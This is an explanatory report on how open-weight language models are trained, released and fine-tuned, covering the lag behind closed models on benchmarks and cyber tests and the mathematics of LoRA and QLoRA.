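# How open-weight language models improved rapidly through fine-tuning and distillation

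## What is an open-weight model, and how is it changed after release?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download. The current line began with LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023 and which soon leaked. By late 2026, companies in China, the United States and Europe were publishing models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and the best of these trailed the best closed models by a few months. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT series, runs only on the machines of its developer or a licensed host, and customers send it text and receive text back through an application programming interface (API).

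The rapid improvement of open models, and its implications for anyone who hopes to control capable AI, depend a good deal on what a developer releases when it publishes weights and how little work it takes to change a model afterwards.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The numbers inside the function that determine these probabilities are called parameters, or weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, though its "mixture-of-experts" design activates only 104 billion at a time. To produce a reply, software picks a token according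 to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

The parameters start out as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the model real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and nudges the parameters so that this probability goes up. Over a text of T tokens, the quantity that the program tries to reduce is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

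which is the model's average surprise per token. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would score 0. Researchers often report the exponential of L instead, under the name perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die.

Pre-training applies this procedure to a huge and varied body of text to produce a base model. A base model mostly just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Post-training, meaning all later training, turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring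 attempts more probable. When the scorer is an automatic check, such as a software test or a known answer to a maths problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many developers add a step called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better answer in each pair.

The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters models, describes the checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) that two open projects published after each stage. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with an alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

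Training an ordinary model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so token counts show approximately how the computing for any one model is divided among its training stages. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Apple's foundation model was trained on 6.3 trillion tokens in general pre-training, then 1 trillion with more code and mathematics, then 100 billion of long documents. These stages account for about 85%, 14% and a little over 1% of the tokens, though the last stage's share of the computing is somewhat higher because long documents take more computation per token. Developers now call the two later stages mid-training, and all three come before post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that post-training data sets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pre-training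 corpus. For example, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains 50 million tokens, while Apple's first stage alone used 126,000 times as many.

The size of the problem set is a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning uses, because the model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored and may need many attempts per problem. Developers are also doing more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese laboratory, credits the results of its V4.1-Flash model to new pre-training methods together with "larger-scale RL post-training". Pre-training and mid-training therefore take nearly all the compute when a model gets only SFT and a little reinforcement learning, but their share falls as the developer uses more reinforcement learning.

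### Open weights, full openness and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, draws this usual distinction in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Companies often use "open source" for both kinds, so "fully open" is a less ambiguous name for the second. Some models fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

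Few of the best-known models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, classes 14 of its 41 entries as "open source/reproducible". Much of the difference probably comes from the audit's test, which accepts either substantial access to code and data or enough information to support reproduction by outsiders. The audit also covers a different set of models.

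The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026) illustrates what full openness involves. The Swiss team published the final models, a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, the training and evaluation code, and every data set it used, though users must accept a use policy before getting the final models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a 47-page technical report, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes, but without its complete training data, so K3 is open-weight but not fully open. Its licence also places some conditions on large commercial users.

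The labels "open" and "closed" fit releases better than companies, because one company may publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alibaba has long released open models under the Qwen name, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its Qwen4-Max among the models available only through an API.

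### What the holder of the weights can do

An API customer sends text to a model and gets text back, while someone who has the weights has the model itself.

With open weights, researchers can record the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and they can compare a base model with the models trained from it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) needed that comparison to test whether post-training makes models invent more references. Closed services don't offer the base model, so researchers can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between closed models. The study therefore ran its main tests on open checkpoints descended from Meta's Llama 3.1 and from OLMo 2.

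People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it on any data, for any purpose. The payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through an API, but they keep the weights, receive the training data and can refuse the job.

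They can quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot publishes it in a format that uses about four bits per parameter, which reduces the files to roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends. Anyone with the files can use even fewer bits, with some loss of quality.

They can merge models. Take two fine-tuned descendants of the same base, A and B, and average them number by number:

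θ = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

where θ stands for the full list of parameters and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. The result often keeps some of the skills of both, with no further training at all. An API customer can't even attempt this, since it takes both lists of numbers.

People who download an open-weight model can also run it without the developer knowing. Their requests never reach the developer's servers, so the developer has no log to review and can't filter or refuse them. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the bank Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Revolut's own servers.

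No one can take back an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it, either. Access to a hosted model can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not identify users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off the service for everyone, including Americans. The Japanese technology site @IT recounts the episode in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), drawing on a letter by Mozilla's chief technology officer, who uses it to argue for open models. Smaller changes are common. On 14 September 2026, DeepSeek began answering API requests for its older V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash. Customers who relied on V4-Pro's particular behavior lost it that day, while companies with a copy of its weights could keep using it.

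All of this requires powerful hardware. Kimi K3 needs a server with many graphics processors, and Digital Trends expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Many people who use an open model therefore do so through an API, as they would with a closed model, but they can choose and change the host. The hardware requirements may be less strict than they seem. The news digest Glonce (2026) reports the firm Axel Labs' claim that it ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, unmodified, on a single consumer graphics card, with most of the weights in 468 gibibytes of ordinary memory, though that is still far more memory than a home computer has.

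### Why nobody fine-tunes from nothing

A group that wants a model for tax law, for example, downloads a base model, or one that already has some post-training, and trains it further instead of starting from random weights. The obvious reason is cost, since most groups cannot afford to train on trillions of tokens but many can afford to train on 50 million.

The other reason is that fine-tuning would not work without pre-training. Fifty million tokens of questions and answers are far too few to teach a model a language, let alone arithmetic, programming and the contents of an encyclopaedia. They can teach a model that already has this knowledge which parts to use and how to present them. Reinforcement learning depends on the base model even more, because it can only reinforce successes. A model with random parameters would produce gibberish and score zero on every attempt, so there would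 be no successes to reinforce. The OLMo 3 version that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning could be trained this way only because pre-training had already left it able to get some answers right.

So most models are built on someone else's. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several examples: the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and a team at Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models, built Zephyr on Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. Large American firms do the same. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Hugging Face found that most open models above 100 billion parameters from the United States between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of those adaptations were only quantised copies or conversions for a particular chip, so the finding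 is better evidence of who supplies the base models than of who improved them.

The base model holds most of the knowledge, but later training may account for most of the recent progress. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its own base models over the years, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. The data are limited. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to measure on, it changed how it splits text into tokens during those years, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. But if Mowshowitz's conclusion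 is even roughly right, someone who downloads a strong base model may still gain a great deal from the later stages of training, which are the ones they have some hope of affording.

Those later stages need good examples, which can come from a better model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs may be text, which any API customer can collect, or the teacher's probabilities for each token. The probabilities carry more information, but closed services mostly withhold them.

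### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

The dates up to August 2026 come from Lambert's timeline, which has more entries than the table below. For the later entries, Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) confirms that the DeepSeek weights are free to download, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covers Moonshot's newest model, and Glonce is the only source for the Qwen4 entry.

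| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
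| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba |

Meta led the early part of the list and Chinese laboratories dominate the later part, though American companies still release open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), includes Amazon's Ergo in its comparison of 3 December.

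The next open-weight releases are less certain. The Chinese company MiniMax has described its M4 model in a technical report and promises to release the weights soon. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, as it had said it would, but it launched GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers with no release date for the weights. According to Xataka, Z.ai says it will release them once it finishes security hardening.

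## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

In measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were two to ten months behind the best closed ones, with most estimates between four and seven months. Since 2023, the gap has narrowed when a strong open model came out and widened again when a closed company released something better, rather than shrinking steadily. Its measured size also depends a good deal on the choice of tests.

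### Points at one date, months at one score

Researchers measure the gap in two ways. They can subtract the best open-weight model's score from the best closed model's score on a given date, which gives a gap in points. They can also measure the lag, which is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score. The lag is easier to interpret, since few people know how large a difference in capability eight points on an index represents.

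Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes a table of models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.00, higher than any earlier model in the table. The first open-weight model to beat it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, which scored 151.60. The lag behind GPT-5 was therefore 256 days, or 8.4 months.

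Measuring back from the same release, Kimi K2.6, gives a shorter lag. No closed model scored above 151.60 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 followed 153 days (five months) later. The two figures differ because closed models barely improved between August and November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 overtook more than three months of closed releases at once.

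On 20 April the gap was 6.1 points, measured from the best closed model in the table, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

### Epoch's estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's first widely reported estimate, from a 2024 study, was that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about a year. TIME cited the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it estimated the average since January at four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

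These numbers fall steeply and then rise slightly, and a good part of the fall probably comes from differences in how the lag was measured. The October 2025 average covers the whole period since January 2023, including the time when the 2024 study found a lag of a year.

The four-month figure also relies on a lenient test for catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. For each day, it finds the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

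Epoch also revises the scores of models that have not changed. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 editions of its table, OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.16 to 147.27 and the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 rose from 134.84 to 140.60, which narrowed the gap between them from 9.3 points to 6.7.

### Cyber attacks, private tests and long tasks

Governments care more about particular abilities than about averages, and cyber attacks are the best-studied case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

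AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading closed model for cyber tasks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The overall lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, but the improvement is mainly on the short tasks, since the lag of almost seven months on the networks is still within the older range.

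In April 2026, before AISI's comparison, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so the result doesn't show how soon open models will match the newer closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release, but still well below the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on a cyber version of the ECI, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

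*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the largest lags. It draws about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. The current lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not public.

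Task length gives another yardstick. The research group METR estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months. Since closed models' task lengths were doubling every 5.5 months, a closed model at any given date could handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as an open model could. Mozilla also has open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but METR had tested few open models. A commenter under *How far behind are open models* noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for a Kimi K2 version from November 2025.

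Later estimates still differ. In November 2026, Hugging Face estimated a lag of 2 to 5 months, while another estimate from the same month was nine months.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3, which came out on 26 December 2024, has at least three different lags:

- On the ECI it scored 133.13, a level that closed models had first passed with OpenAI's o1-preview that September, so it was 3.5 months behind.
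- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used four benchmarks from that period and judged it level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is another composite of many benchmarks. Using version 4.1 of it, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched DeepSeek-V3 to Claude 3 Opus and got 9.8 months.

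Version 4.1 of the index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026. As yaroslavvb warns, the earliest models all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. For example, the index ranks Solar Mini, a model from early 2024, above Llama 2 70B and other stronger open models of the time.

Even within one field, two tests can give opposite rankings. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests detecting software vulnerabilities, but lost by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-building. This may be one reason Epoch finds that open models lag further behind in cybersecurity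 than in general capabilities.

Open developers may also tune their models towards public benchmarks. Epoch suspects this because open models tend to do worse on private tests, and the near-doubling of the lag in *How far behind are open models* also suggests it. But some of that difference could be spurious. People who run private tests often send their questions to outside hosting companies instead of the Chinese developer, and faulty hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the "private" benchmarks, which could have let closed models cross thresholds early. So eight to ten months may overstate the lag on those benchmarks, though the analysis speculates that the lag in real work is even larger.

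Epoch tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for. In September 2026 it found open models about seven months behind, which gives some support to the tuning explanation. But the test is small, with 60 photographs of three builds, and it also depends on visual reasoning, at which open models might be weak for other reasons.

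The lags here are measured between release dates, so they leave out the time a company keeps a finished closed model before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a delay of at most 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos. An open model that trails the best public model by four months could therefore trail the best existing one by considerably more. Cloutier and colleagues don't think these delays explain why open models have recently caught up faster, because the delays are not new. Some closed models are never released publicly, and Epoch can score those only if enough of their results are public.

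The last difference, how useful models are beyond their benchmark scores, is the hardest to measure. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, and that this matters most when a user keeps bringing new problems. He also thinks Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed ones do, because good scores help them raise money and win users. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their composite. This is partly because of the software Anthropic has built around Fable.

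Mozilla's figures fit this too. On a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. However, Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the open model GLM-5.2 lived up to its reputation, and that AI researchers he knows were still using it weeks after its release.

### Has the gap closed?

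The rows below use scores from Epoch's May 2026 table to track the gap in points. Each row shows where open and closed models stood just after the named release.

| Date | New release | Best closed score | Best open score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 70B (open) | GPT-4, 125.96 | 113.14 | 12.8 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 129.05 | 1.0 |
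| 17 December 2024 | o1 (closed) | 142.83 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.40 | 13.4 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | o1, 142.83 | 139.86 | 3.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (closed) | 147.27 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.86 | 7.4 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B update (open) | Grok 4, 147.43 | 145.81 | 1.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 153.45 | Qwen3-235B update, 145.81 | 7.6 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (open) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.19 | 148.22 | 6.0 |
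| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 157.73 | Kimi K2.5, 148.22 | 9.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (open) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 151.60 | 6.1 |

The gap has repeatedly narrowed and widened. Llama 3.1 nearly closed it, but OpenAI's o1, which "reasons" at length before answering, then made it wider than before. DeepSeek closed most of that gap in five weeks, reducing it to 9.7 points with V3 and then to 3.0 with R1. In April, OpenAI's o3 restored about two-fifths of closed models' lost lead. The smallest gaps mean little on their own because each score is uncertain by several points. For example, Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28.

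Open releases narrowed the gap to between one and three points in 2024 and 2025, but only to about six points in early 2026. This agrees with *How far behind are open models*, which finds that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

Cloutier and colleagues see the opposite trend. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and choose new benchmarks for each. They then measure how long open models take to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era, a revised DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

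The estimates conflict partly because they treat the first DeepSeek-R1 differently. *How far behind are open models* counts it as crossing several of o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months, which makes early 2025 a low point for the gap. Cloutier and colleagues count the gap as lasting until May, because the same model fell 12.1 points short on their composite. The halving also depends heavily on which closed model starts each era, since there are only three eras. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it.

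The safest conclusion is that open models have stayed months behind closed ones, with no reliable trend towards either parity or a wider gap. Lambert finds it surprising that closed companies did not pull further ahead from the second half of 2025, given how much more computing power they have for training and research. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he observes that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller.

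### Standings in September 2026

On 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open model on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, with 51 points to Claude Fable 5's 60. GPT-5.4 had reached 51 in March, so yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind. By 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on version 4.1.1. The top four models were closed, and the next four were open. The gap on the ECI was five points the same day.

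Kimi K3's results varied by type of work. It led a ranking in which developers vote on website code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents in a command line, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed Fable 5 by more on real software-engineering problems, scoring 81.2 against 86.6. Most of these figures come from the models' own developers.

The September standings predate DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and newer closed models. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so a three-point gap can be out of date within weeks. Scores from later versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable with these, because a new version can change the gap between two models even when the models themselves are unchanged.

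## How does low-rank adaptation make fine-tuning cheap?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, called an adapter. This takes several times less memory because the computer doesn't have to store gradients and other values for updating the frozen parameters. QLoRA, a 2023 refinement, also compresses the frozen parameters, which made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

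### The memory bill for full fine-tuning

For a small group, fitting everything that training needs into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) is often harder than getting enough computing power. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about six hours.

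Running a model at 16-bit precision takes two bytes per parameter. Training it also requires a gradient for every parameter, which is a number that shows which way to nudge the parameter and how strongly. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers (rules for turning gradients into nudges), keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Single nudges are often too small for a 16-bit number to register, so the training software keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on the memory needs of very large models, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the bill is:

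| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| All of it | 16 | 112 GB |

This leaves out the activations, the intermediate results that the software stores until it has computed the gradients. Their size grows with the number and length of texts in each batch. A consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory can therefore run this model comfortably but has far too little to train it in the ordinary way.

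### Replacing a large update with two thin matrices

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector W₀x. Full fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to W₀, and ΔW contains as many numbers as W₀ does. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built the update out of two thin matrices instead:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person fine-tuning the model chooses the rank r, usually between 8 and 64. The constant α scales the update. Dividing α by r lets people try a different rank without searching from scratch for a good learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step.

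A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers back to full width. The update can therefore respond to only r features of the input and push the output in only r directions, but it has far fewer numbers to train. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 32,768 each, for a total of 65,536, or 1 for every 256 in the original.

Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

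During training, the software still passes gradients backwards through W₀ to reach earlier layers, but it computes no gradient for W₀ itself and keeps no running averages or 32-bit copy for it. A rank-8 adapter covering every matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 20 million numbers. At 16 bytes each they take 0.32 GB, and the frozen weights take 14 GB, so the total before activations is about 14.3 GB, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning.

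After training, the user can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result. This merged model has the same size and shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Earlier adapter methods inserted extra layers, which the GPU had to process one after another. When Hu and colleagues timed these methods on GPT-2 Medium with one short input at a time, the extra layers made the model 21% to 30% slower.

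The largest test in the LoRA paper was on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA cut its training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, a little over threefold. The starting figure is only about 7 bytes per parameter, compared with 16 in the table. Starting from 16 bytes, the reduction would be eightfold. In both cases, the frozen model takes up almost all of the remaining 350 GB.

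LoRA saves less computation than memory. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from an American AI company, works out how much. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the input and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own small matrices. The ratio is

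(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

which for N = 4096 and r = 8 comes to 67%, a saving of about a third per token. The saving shrinks if LoRA needs more steps to learn the same thing. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached the same stage of a reasoning task with 0.95 times the compute of full fine-tuning at rank 8, and 0.85 times at rank 64, because it took 56% and 13% more steps. Each setting ran only once, so the ratios are rough.

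### Why so few numbers can be enough

The idea behind LoRA came from an experiment on how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a model's parameters θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers z:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here P is a fixed random rule that spreads the few numbers in z over all the parameters. The researchers lengthened z until the model reached 90% of the score that full fine-tuning gave. If full fine-tuning got 85% of answers right, for example, the target was 76.5%. The task's intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of z that reached this target.

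For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, adjusting 207 numbers was enough for a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. A similar task with about a hundred times as much training data took 774. The number needed fell steadily as pre-training went on, and it was generally lower for larger models. Fine-tuning has less to specify when the base model is better, so LoRA should become more useful as open base models improve.

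This evidence has two weaknesses, though. Ninety per cent is a lenient target on questions with two possible answers, because guessing gets about half of them right. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low rank, since a random rule controlled by 200 numbers can change every matrix in all directions at once. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the update has a low rank and tested this directly. When they adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the model scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64 on turning questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference within the noise.

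A footnote in the LoRA paper suggests that retraining the whole model could beat LoRA at a small rank if the new task were in a language missing from pre-training. Later work on harder material supports this caution. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) examined how full fine-tuning changes a model's matrices when it learns programming and mathematics, and found updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. So full fine-tuning does not produce low-rank updates on such material. When LoRA works, it is because a low-rank update can often do nearly as well as a high-rank one.

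### QLoRA: compressing the frozen model

Fine-tuning with LoRA uses nearly all its memory to hold the model's original weights, which training doesn't change. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) stored each of these weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on top.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so QLoRA first splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, which brings every number to between −1 and 1. Because the blocks are small, an unusually large weight reduces precision only for the few weights in its own block. QLoRA then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Weights roughly follow a bell curve, with most of them near zero, so its format, 4-bit NormalFloat, places the levels closer together near zero and farther apart towards the ends. Each level is then used about equally often,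 whereas some evenly spaced levels would rarely be used. Averaged over models of up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 27.4 with NormalFloat, 31.1 with an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format and 34.3 with 4-bit integers.

To recover the weights, the software also needs the number by which it divided each block. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter. Double quantisation compresses the constants as well, storing each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. The overhead becomes

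8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per parameter

which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion parameters.

The GPU can't usefully multiply with the 4-bit codes, so the software expands each matrix to 16 bits whenever a multiplication needs it. Gradients flow back through the expanded weights to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits and is the only part that changes. A long training example can briefly fill the GPU's memory, which could crash the run, so a paged optimiser moves Adam's running averages into the computer's ordinary memory until the next update needs them.

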